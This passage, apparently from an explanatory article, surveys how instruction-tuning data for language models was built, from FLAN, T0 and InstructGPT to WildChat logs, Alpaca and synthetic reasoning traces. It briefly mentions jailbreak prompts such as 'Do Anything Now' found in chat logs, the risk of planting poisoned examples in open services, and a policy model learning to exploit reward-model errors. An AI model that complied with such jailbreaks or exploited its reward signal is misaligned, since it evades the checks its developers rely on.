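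Even this doesn't guarantee that a task is entirely new to the model. Deciding which datasets belong together is partly subjective, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The pretraining text may also have contained examples of the task. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to training data for that task. Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining text for passages from their test sets. They found many, including nearly all the background passages of two reading tests, but FLAN did no better overall on the test sets with more overlap.

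### What FLAN could and could not do

These are zero-shot scores on six of the datasets. FLAN's are averages over its templates.

| Dataset | Task | LaMDA-PT (untuned) | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R3 | Entailment | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| OpenbookQA | Science questions | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 21.9 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| WMT '14 | French to English | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
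| StoryCloze | Choosing a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun reference | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. Translation improved even though LaMDA-PT's pretraining text was about 90% English and the tuning mixture for this test contained no translation data. The untuned model must already have had much of the ability, and instruction tuning let people use it simply by asking.

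FLAN's best-known result, beating zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, uses a more generous scoring method. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues used the template that had scored best on a separate set of labelled examples. With templates chosen this way, zero-shot FLAN also beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10 datasets. A person with a new task usually has no such examples and so can't test which wording works best.

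FLAN beat its own base model on only three of the seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun reference, but most of the losses were small. The score fell from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, and by one point on WinoGrande. The tasks' resemblance to ordinary text continuation can't fully explain the losses, because the score rose by almost 13 points on StoryCloze, where the model chooses an ending for a short story.

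### T0 and prompts from volunteers

Sanh and colleagues also converted existing datasets, but they asked other researchers to write the templates. They built a tool for this and put out an open call. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets. Each prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. Otherwise the organisers encouraged variety. For example, one contributor wrote a prompt for a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora in the voice of a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two posts.

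T0 is a single model of 11 billion parameters, trained with four kinds of task held out: entailment, pronoun reference, sentence completion, and telling apart the senses of a word. Sanh and colleagues held out entailment partly because most people find it intuitive without having practised it. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, with about one sixteenth as many parameters. Each T0 score is the median over all the prompts for that dataset, which is a harder standard than reporting the score from the best template, as FLAN did.

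The two tests on which T0 scored below GPT-3 were HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where FLAN had also struggled. Sanh and colleagues found that removing the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's score from 33.65% to 57.93%, but removing them from the WinoGrande prompts made no substantial difference.

The two teams found different effects from writing more templates per dataset. Wei and colleagues trained versions of FLAN with one, four and ten templates per dataset and found almost no difference. This surprised them, because they had written ten to stop the model from overfitting to any one wording. Sanh and colleagues found a clear benefit. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across prompts on 7.

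One possible reason is size. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model as large as FLAN does not easily overfit to a single task. Sanh and colleagues suspect that their own prompts differ more from one another. Nobody has isolated either cause in these experiments, and the two base models were also pretrained differently. For a small model, the T0 result is probably the better guide.

### Super-NaturalInstructions and openly submitted tasks

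Both FLAN and T0 started from well-known datasets. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead asked contributors to submit whole tasks for *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The 88 contributors included students at Arizona State University who took part as a class project. Some contributors adapted published datasets. Others used intermediate steps of earlier data collection, such as rating questions that crowdworkers had written for a quiz, or made up small exercises, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters. The collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, and 576 of the tasks are in languages other than English.

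Anyone could submit a task through GitHub. An automatic check looked for missing fields, duplicate items and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instruction, usually over four to six rounds, and decided whether to include the task. Finally, crowdworkers commented on typos and unclear wording in the English tasks.

The instructions are also much more detailed than FLAN's. Each has a definition of the task, followed by examples of correct and incorrect answers with a short explanation of each example. Contributors reused the original dataset's guidelines where they could, so some of the text was first written for paid human annotators.

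| | FLAN | T0's prompt pool | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | The research team | 36 volunteers | 88 contributors |
| Datasets or tasks | 62 | 177 | 1,616 |
| Instructions | 620 | 2,073 | 1,616 |
| Average length of instruction, in words | 8.2 | 24.8 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues held out 154 tasks in twelve categories for testing. They removed every training task that came from the same original dataset as a test task. Otherwise, a model could be trained to write questions about a set of passages and then tested on answering questions about the same passages. The removal left only 757 tasks for training the English model.

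That model, Tk-Instruct, has 11 billion parameters and scored 9.9 points higher than the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on 119 unseen English tasks. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer. The test favoured Tk-Instruct because, unlike InstructGPT, it had trained on hundreds of other tasks in the same format, with the same kind of short answers. OpenAI's comparison, which used prompts from its own customers, favoured InstructGPT's data for a similar reason.

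### Flan 2022

In 2022 Google combined the three collections and added dialogue, programming and examples of step-by-step reasoning. The resulting Flan 2022 collection has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested which parts mattered by fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different versions of the collection, so differences in the results come from the data.

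They also trained the model on each of the older collections. The main held-out test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. With no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 after the original FLAN data, 46.1 after the full T0 pool and 50.3 after Flan 2022. Super-NaturalInstructions led to the lowest score even though it had by far the most tasks of the older collections.

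In a second set of comparisons, Longpre and colleagues removed one technique at a time from Flan 2022. Each cell gives the zero-shot score and then the few-shot score. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which an earlier Google model had done worse than the average person. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were both held out of training.

| Version | Tasks in the training data | Worked reasoning | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
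|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| No worked reasoning | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| No added reversed tasks | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| No balancing of sources | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| No few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |

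Flan 2022 presents some training items with an instruction alone (zero-shot) and others after two, three or five solved examples (few-shot). For some tasks, the target response includes a step-by-step explanation as well as the answer. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues found that making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot could greatly improve zero-shot results, although they had expected training with solved examples to make the model worse without them. The best share of few-shot prompts was anywhere between 10% and 90%, so a developer doesn't need to tune it carefully.

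The claim in the paper's abstract that this mixing improves performance "in all settings" is too strong. Removing the few-shot prompts lowered every few-shot score, including MMLU by 13.7 points, but raised the zero-shot scores for worked reasoning and BIG-Bench Hard. Removing the examples with worked reasoning, by contrast, lowered all eight scores in the table.

The older collections already contained some reversed tasks. Longpre and colleagues added more for the new material, with three reversed examples for every ten ordinary ones. In a reversed programming task, for instance, the model sees the code and has to write the problem that the code solves. They also rearranged the examples with worked reasoning, so that the model sometimes has to write the question from the answer and the explanation.

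Adding reversals made almost no difference on tasks in the training data, but it raised zero-shot MMLU scores by 8.6 points, the largest zero-shot gain on that benchmark from any of the four techniques. Sanh and colleagues had found a similar effect with T0, whose median score rose on 9 of 11 held-out datasets when they added prompts that changed a dataset's original task. Reversal seems to work by giving the model more kinds of task to train on, and it requires only a few extra templates.

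To decide how much weight to give each data source, Longpre and colleagues started from an equal mixture and left out one source at a time. The MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 44.7 without the T0 data and to 45.7 without the original FLAN data. It fell only to 46.8 without Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplied more than 1,500 of the tasks. They used these results to narrow the options, then chose the final weights by judgement.

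The size of the gain from balancing is uncertain. Balancing raised the zero-shot MMLU score by 4.9 points in the table above, but in the leave-one-out experiment the weighted mixture scored only 0.8 points higher on MMLU than the equal one, and it did slightly worse on worked reasoning. MMLU scores improved in both cases, but neither figure is a safe estimate for another model.

Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, training models on random subsets of 8 to 1,873. For every model except the smallest, MMLU scores kept rising as tasks were added. Scores on tasks that were always in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, since each task made up a shrinking share of the mixture. The researchers caution that more tasks from a single source may add little.

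The choice of tasks doesn't fully explain differences in performance. About 94% of the tasks in Meta's OPT-IML collection also appear in Google's Flan 2022, but Meta's 175-billion-parameter model scored 49.1 zero-shot on MMLU, slightly below Google's 3-billion-parameter model. Longpre and colleagues suspect that formatting accounts for much of the gap. Their templates vary the position of the instruction, the spacing, the separators, and whether the prompt lists the possible answers. The two projects also used different base models, so this remains a guess.

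Longpre and Roberts (2023), in Google's post on the collection, also called *The Flan Collection*, describe the techniques as cheap and easy to implement. They also recommend the resulting model, Flan-T5, to people who need a model for only one task. When fine-tuned on a single task, Flan-T5 trained faster than plain T5 and usually scored higher. On tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 without further training sometimes outperformed fine-tuned T5.

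### What templates cannot supply

A template can reword an item, but the answer still comes from the dataset. FLAN and T0 both cut off target responses at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and for classification the target is often a single word. Training on these targets can teach a model to give the right answer in the right form, but it provides little practice at explaining a decision or writing a long letter.

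The datasets also lean towards tasks that are easy to mark, because researchers built many of them as benchmarks and favoured questions with one correct answer. People often ask an assistant for a draft, a plan or advice, which are hard to benchmark. Reversed templates help a little by turning a label into a request for writing. According to Longpre and colleagues, other groups were using model-written examples by early 2023 to cover creative work and open-ended conversation.

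Even tuned models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded. On CB, a small entailment test, FLAN averaged 64.1% across its templates and 83.9% with the best one. CB has only 56 items, which exaggerates such gaps, but users of a finished model also can't be sure which phrasing will work best. Base models can be even more sensitive. Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts with GPT-3 on another entailment test. The prompt from GPT-3's own paper scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53%, close to chance.

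FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence. Real requests can include background, several conditions and a change of mind halfway through, which hand-written templates rarely include.

Developers still use these collections, but mix them with many other datasets. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining data included part of the Flan collection. Only a small number of Flan 2022's tasks contained worked reasoning, which has since become much more important. The responses used to train models such as Olmo 3 Think far exceed FLAN's 256-token limit.

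## Examples written by people, and how ChatGPT-style models were made

For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write the kinds of responses that existing datasets lacked, such as advertisements, story ideas and replies to emails. OpenAI also needed realistic prompts, which were scarce at first because GPT-3's users seldom sent it plain instructions.

### Collecting the prompts

The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for some prompts on any task they could think of, and others that combined an instruction with several solved examples, such as tweets labelled by sentiment. The contractors based a third group on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, which lets customers' software send prompts to its models. To protect the applicants' privacy, one contractor reduced the applications to vague task descriptions before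 others wrote prompts from them.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this data and offered it to customers in early 2021. Customers began sending it instructions, which the researchers could collect for further training. The researchers took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on their prompts. They did not use prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get there.

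The researchers removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with a long shared opening, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. They also filtered prompts containing personal information out of the training data. They put all of each user's prompts in either the training set or a test set. Otherwise, a company that had sent a hundred similar requests for product descriptions could have supplied both training and test examples.

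The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, with 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. The contractors' prompts contained fewer than 11,295 distinct instructions, because the researchers made several examples from one instruction by varying the solved cases shown with it. Most prompts in the later stages came from customers, who supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 used to train the model that predicts people's preferences and all 31,144 used in reinforcement learning.

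Most responses were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The solved-case prompts probably explain much of this, since the correct response to a tweet might be just "Positive". InstructGPT's SFT data was therefore more like academic data than its reputation suggests, though it did include stories, plans and letters. Over 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages.

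### Choosing and instructing the contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Because some prompts would be sensitive, Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates marked text that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared their choices with their own.
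- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, so the test selected people who already shared much of the researchers' judgement. The fourth part was a substitute for choosing people by demographic group, which OpenAI said it could not legally do. OpenAI then trained the people it chose, gave them written instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

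InstructGPT's contractors had to work out what each user wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. When producing training data, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, because OpenAI had not yet decided when the model should refuse a request. In the final evaluations they reversed this order, because OpenAI cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness.

Even these selected contractors agreed only about 73% of the time when two of them compared the same pair of responses. For most comparisons in the training data, only one contractor gave a judgment, which saved money but left any disagreement unrecorded.

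### The three stages

The contractors' responses were the training targets for SFT. In the next stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and produces a single score, r. For each pair, the loss is

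loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred response. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

Reinforcement learning came last, with customers' prompts as the inputs and the reward model's output as the score. But a reward model makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

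adjusted reward = r − 0.02 × log(probability under the current model / probability under the SFT model)

The penalty grows as the model moves further from its SFT behaviour. If the current model makes a response ten times as probable as the SFT model does, the penalty is about 0.05. The final version of InstructGPT also continued to train on some pretraining text, to reduce drops in performance on public benchmarks.

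On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, the contractors rated GPT-3's responses lowest. A carefully chosen few-shot prompt improved GPT-3's ratings, SFT improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. The contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to the SFT model 73.4% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often.

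The 73.4% figure does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The SFT model in that comparison had trained for 16 epochs, while reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, trained for two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. Reinforcement learning also used about twelve times as much compute as training the SFT model.

### Why sixteen epochs helped

Developers usually check for overfitting by tracking the validation loss, which is the loss on examples kept out of training, and a rise is normally a reason to stop. In OpenAI's SFT runs, the validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but training for more epochs continued to improve both reward-model scores and human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score.

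They do not explain the pattern in detail, but the two measures test different things. Validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one contractor's exact words, while a person judges the response the model writes.

Extra training can raise the loss on held-out responses without making the model's answers worse, because the model can become overconfident in particular wordings. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Peru. "Lima" and "The capital of Peru is Lima" are both good answers. After one epoch, the model might give "Lima" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "The" a probability of 0.3. After many epochs, these might be 0.9 and 0.05. If the held-out response begins with "The", the loss on that word rises from 1.2 to 3.0, yet the extra training may have made the model more reliable at answering directly and then stopping.

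This result shows that validation loss alone is a poor guide to when to stop SFT. It came from a dataset of fewer than 13,000 prompts, so it doesn't mean that a developer with millions of examples should train for 16 epochs.

### The comparison with FLAN and T0 data

To compare their SFT data with FLAN's and T0's, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on each of the two academic collections. They used about a million of T0's examples so that the two collections would be close in size. For each collection, they tried different training settings and kept the model with the highest reward-model score. Both of the models they kept had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of prompts in the contractors' dataset.

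When contractors compared each model with the SFT model on customers' prompts, they preferred the FLAN-trained model's responses 29.8% of the time and the T0-trained model's 26.8% of the time. The paper describes these models as "slightly worse", which understates the gap, since the contractors chose the SFT model more than twice as often as either. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 did with a good few-shot prompt and no further training.

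Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time. InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, so these figures, though often quoted in support of human-written data, are weaker evidence about the datasets than the comparisons with the SFT model.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the mix of tasks differs. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they doubt that academic datasets contain enough variety in their inputs. They suggest that a model meant for the widest range of requests should train on both kinds of data.

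The choice of judges may also have helped the SFT model in the main evaluation. They came from the same small team that had written its training responses, and people may favour answers that resemble their own. The separate group of contractors reduces this concern for the comparison with GPT-3, although those contractors came from the same suppliers.

### What changed for ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three stages but with different data. OpenAI (2022) says that human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. It then mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. The base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.

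A model can learn things from a conversation that it cannot learn from a single instruction and response, such as how to revise an earlier answer. For example, a trainer playing the user might ask for a dinner recipe and then mention a nut allergy. The trainer, now writing as the assistant, has to change the recipe without starting from scratch. OpenAI says the dialogue format allows ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes.

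The trainers could also see a model's suggested responses while they wrote. Some of the "human" data may therefore contain phrasing or content that came from a model. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, selected one of the chatbot's messages at random, and generated alternatives for trainers to rank. It repeated the process several times.

OpenAI acknowledged that the ideal response depends on what the model knows, while a human trainer writes from their own knowledge. More careful writing cannot fully solve this problem. If a trainer gives the correct founding date of a small museum that the model has never encountered, training on that response may teach the model to state dates confidently even when it lacks reliable information. If the trainer writes "I don't know" about something the model does know, training may encourage the model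 to decline questions it could have answered.

The trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked more thorough, and OpenAI partly blamed this for ChatGPT's wordiness.

OpenAI did not say how many trainers took part, how many conversations they wrote, or what the work cost. It also did not say what share of the data was new dialogue and what share was converted InstructGPT data, or how often trainers accepted a model's suggestions. The announcement explains the method well but does not give enough detail to reproduce the dataset.

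### Dolly and OpenAssistant

ChatGPT's success made other developers want instruction data they could use freely. The software company Databricks had built its Dolly model using examples that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that customers wanted to use Dolly commercially, but that OpenAI's terms did not allow anyone to use its models' output to build a competing model.

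Databricks therefore held a contest for its 5,000 employees to write replacements. Ghodsi called the exercise "reverse Jeopardy" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The employees wrote more than 15,000 examples in eight categories. Seven of these, including brainstorming, summarisation and answering questions about a given text, came from the InstructGPT paper, and the eighth was for anything else. Databricks says it barred contributors from using generative AI or any website except Wikipedia.

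Dolly's main contribution was a human-written dataset that Databricks released with few legal restrictions, under a licence that lets other developers use it commercially. Databricks did not consider the 12-billion-parameter model trained on this data state of the art, but said that it followed instructions surprisingly well compared with its base model.

OpenAssistant was a larger project that relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people. One volunteer might write an opening prompt, several others would reply as the assistant, and more people could continue from any of those replies, producing branching trees of messages. Other volunteers rated the messages and ranked competing replies.

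Writing prompts was much more popular than answering them. Of the 66,497 trees in the full collection, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt with no reply yet, and only 10,968 were complete. The organisers chose by lottery which prompts would continue, and gave more points for replying as the assistant because it took more effort. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which ranked contributors by the complaints and negative ratings they received.

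Despite the large number of volunteers, the range of views in the data is uneven. A small number of very active people wrote much of it. In a survey announced on the project's Discord server, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey had only 270 self-selected respondents, so it is a rough guide to the volunteers as a whole.

Kilcher and colleagues claim that models trained on the data consistently outperformed their base models, but their results do not fully support this. On a set of standard tests, Falcon-40B's average rose from 72.29 to 74.04 after training on only the top-ranked conversations. Pythia-12B's average fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28.

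The two Falcon models show how much the choice of data affected the results. One trained only on top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations, and the other trained on OpenAssistant mixed with other instruction datasets:

| Model | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, mixed data | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
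| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The model trained only on the best conversations written by volunteers had a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but could solve few programming problems. Training on good conversations could make a model pleasant to talk to without giving it ChatGPT's other abilities.

### WildChat and logs of real use

People writing for a dataset have to imagine what a user might ask. Logs of real conversations avoid this problem, though the responses usually come from a model. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm their consent, but did not need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

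The team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details. They also replaced IP addresses with codes. These codes can still be used to link conversations that may come from the same person, which is useful for research but weakens anonymity.

Real users wrote much longer prompts than the people who contributed to open datasets. The averages below are in tokens, and cover each turn of a conversation:

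| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Prompt length | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees | Employees | 110 | 91 |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | Mostly volunteers | 33 | 212 |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 296 | 441 |

About 41% of WildChat conversations had more than one turn. English accounted for 53% of the turns, and Chinese and Russian were the next most common languages. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or help with writing, 6.7% concerned programming, and 6.3% asked for facts. These figures support OpenAI's point about academic datasets, although people who seek out a free, anonymous chatbot may not be typical users.

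Real use also includes material that dataset organisers would normally discourage. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of user messages in WildChat as toxic. Most of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. That filter flagged 0.53% of user messages in OpenAssistant and none in Dolly. Many WildChat users had also copied prompts from the internet that were meant to get around the chatbot's restrictions. One, known as "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times. Such material is valuable for safety research, but a developer who trains on it without checking it may teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

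To test WildChat as training data, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an early, unfiltered version of the logs and called the result WildLlama. On MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, WildLlama averaged 6.35, about the same as Meta's own chat version of the model (6.26) and below GPT-3.5 (7.94). Meta's version did better on the second turn. WildLlama's small lead in the average may be partly due to GPT-4 favoring the style of OpenAI's models, which wrote WildLlama's training responses.

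Logs need more checking as a service becomes better known. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which examines how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used a larger release of WildChat that runs to July 2025. The later data had huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses, and much of the activity did not look like conversation, so the analysis used only conversations from before September 2024. An open service also lets people plant examples meant to change the behaviour of any model trained on its logs.

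### What people contribute now

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. This was workable when most prompts asked for everyday writing, but it is a serious limitation when a model answers advanced questions in medicine or law. A contractor without specialist training may not be able to tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, or write a better one.

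By 2025, data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor were recruiting doctors, lawyers, scientists and experienced programmers for work that includes writing difficult prompts and example answers, correcting responses, and drawing up marking criteria. Professional qualifications help with screening, but a trial task is still useful because an excellent doctor may write unclear explanations or apply the guidelines inconsistently. Developers publish little about what they pay for this work or how much of it goes into SFT rather than preference training and testing, so there is no reliable figure for the cost of an expert-written example.

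In open recipes, models now write many of the responses that contractors would once have written, including many of those used in DeepSeek-R1's final SFT stage. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can often reject wrong answers.

People are harder to replace when answers can't be checked automatically and there is no stronger model to copy. A doctor may notice that a treatment plan is correct in general but unsuitable for a patient with kidney disease. A fluent speaker of a language with little online text can recognise a grammatical translation that nobody would say. People are also still the best source of prompts, because the plausible requests a model generates may not match the problems users will bring to it.

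## Examples written by other models

By late 2022, language models could write whole training examples, including instructions for tasks that no dataset covered. Developers call these synthetic examples. The model that writes the responses is called the teacher, and it can be the model being trained or a stronger one.

### Self-Instruct

GPT-3's habit of answering a request with more requests turned out to be useful. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed it lists of instructions and let it continue them. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one solved case, and repeated these steps:

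1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that it wrote earlier, and have it add new ones.
2. Have GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input, if the task needs one, and a response. For classification tasks, it writes the label first and then an input to match.
4. Discard faulty examples, such as those whose response merely repeats the input.
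5. Add an instruction to the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there.

Writing the label before the input corrects a bias toward one label. When GPT-3 generated the sentences first for a grammar-checking task, most were grammatical, so almost every example would have had the same label.

The similarity test in step 5 uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the series has c words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

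similarity = 2c / (m + n)

and the cutoff is 0.7. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the mountains" share five words out of six each, so they score 0.83 and the newer one is out. "Compose some verses on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the first but shares only "the" with it, so it would get in. The filter removes repeated wording and can miss repeated tasks.

The process used GPT-3 to produce 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the response was acceptable in 58%, and only 54% had no faults at all.

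Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score for word overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The 33-point rise overstates the method's benefit, because untuned GPT-3 often failed to stop, and long, rambling output scores badly on overlap even if it contains the answer. A better comparison is GPT-3 fine-tuned on 50,000 T0 examples, which scored 37.9. Fine-tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions' own training tasks gave 49.5, and adding the synthetic examples raised this to 51.6.

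Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 everyday requests, such as emails and social media posts, and rated the responses themselves. Their model's share of acceptable responses was about 5 points lower than the early InstructGPT's. Adding instructions beyond 16,000 barely improved the model. Having a newer InstructGPT model rewrite the responses to the same instructions improved the result by 10%, so at that point better responses helped more than additional instructions.

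### Alpaca and the stronger teacher

In March 2023, a Stanford team built on this work with *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They reused the 175 seed tasks but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an already tuned model, write both the instructions and the responses. It produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

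In a blind comparison without follow-up questions, five students on the team preferred Alpaca's response 90 times and that of its teacher, text-davinci-003, 89 times. Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. Alpaca's small budget covered only the last step, since Meta had paid for the base model and OpenAI for the teacher.

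### Harder instructions, and instructions from an empty prompt

Instructions generated this way tend to be short and easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites each instruction over several rounds to make it harder. For example, "Suggest a dinner menu" might become a request for a menu for six people, one of whom is allergic to nuts. The next round might add a budget and a shopping list. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on a mix of instructions from all rounds. On the hardest part of their test, human judges preferred WizardLM's responses to ChatGPT's. GPT-4 rated WizardLM above 90% of ChatGPT's level on 17 of 29 skills.

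*Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compared how well the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 rewrote instructions over three rounds. Models trained on the smaller version's instructions scored much higher on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions when a program can check the result. Training on instructions lowered performance when rewriting had made them too complex and hard to understand.

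Magpie, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, needs no seed tasks. A program sends a tuned model only the start of its chat template, up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues the text, usually with something a user would ask. The program then submits that request in the normal way and records the response. From Llama 3 Instruct, the team collected 4 million pairs and selected 300,000 for training. The method costs little and produces varied requests, but the data will lack kinds of requests that the teacher model hasn't learned about from its users.

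### Reasoning, tools and checkers

By 2025, much of the effort had moved from inventing instructions to getting better responses. Many current examples contain a reasoning trace, a long worked solution that comes before the answer. Others record each tool call the teacher model made, the result, and what the model did next. Olmo 3's training data included records of models using real search tools, as well as records in which a model also simulated the tools.

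Developers often have the teacher model attempt a problem several times and keep only the attempts that pass a check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known one, run tests on code, or count words when the instruction is "use fewer than 100 words". DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem and kept the correct ones to build the reasoning part of R1's final SFT data. When a program can't check the responses, as with most writing, developers use another model as the judge, and its mistakes affect which responses they keep.

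Checking answers also changes which problems end up in the data. Suppose the teacher makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 80% of the time, about 13 attempts are kept. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, fewer than one is kept on average, and 44% of such problems drop out (0.95¹⁶ = 0.44). Without a limit on responses per problem, easy problems dominate the data. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, since a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time.

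This may partly explain why *OpenThoughts* found no significant benefit from any of the answer filters it tried. Collecting up to 16 responses per question did help. The paper also found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. Developers should therefore compare teachers by training small models on their responses, because the teachers' own scores can mislead.

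### Instruction data at the scale of pretraining

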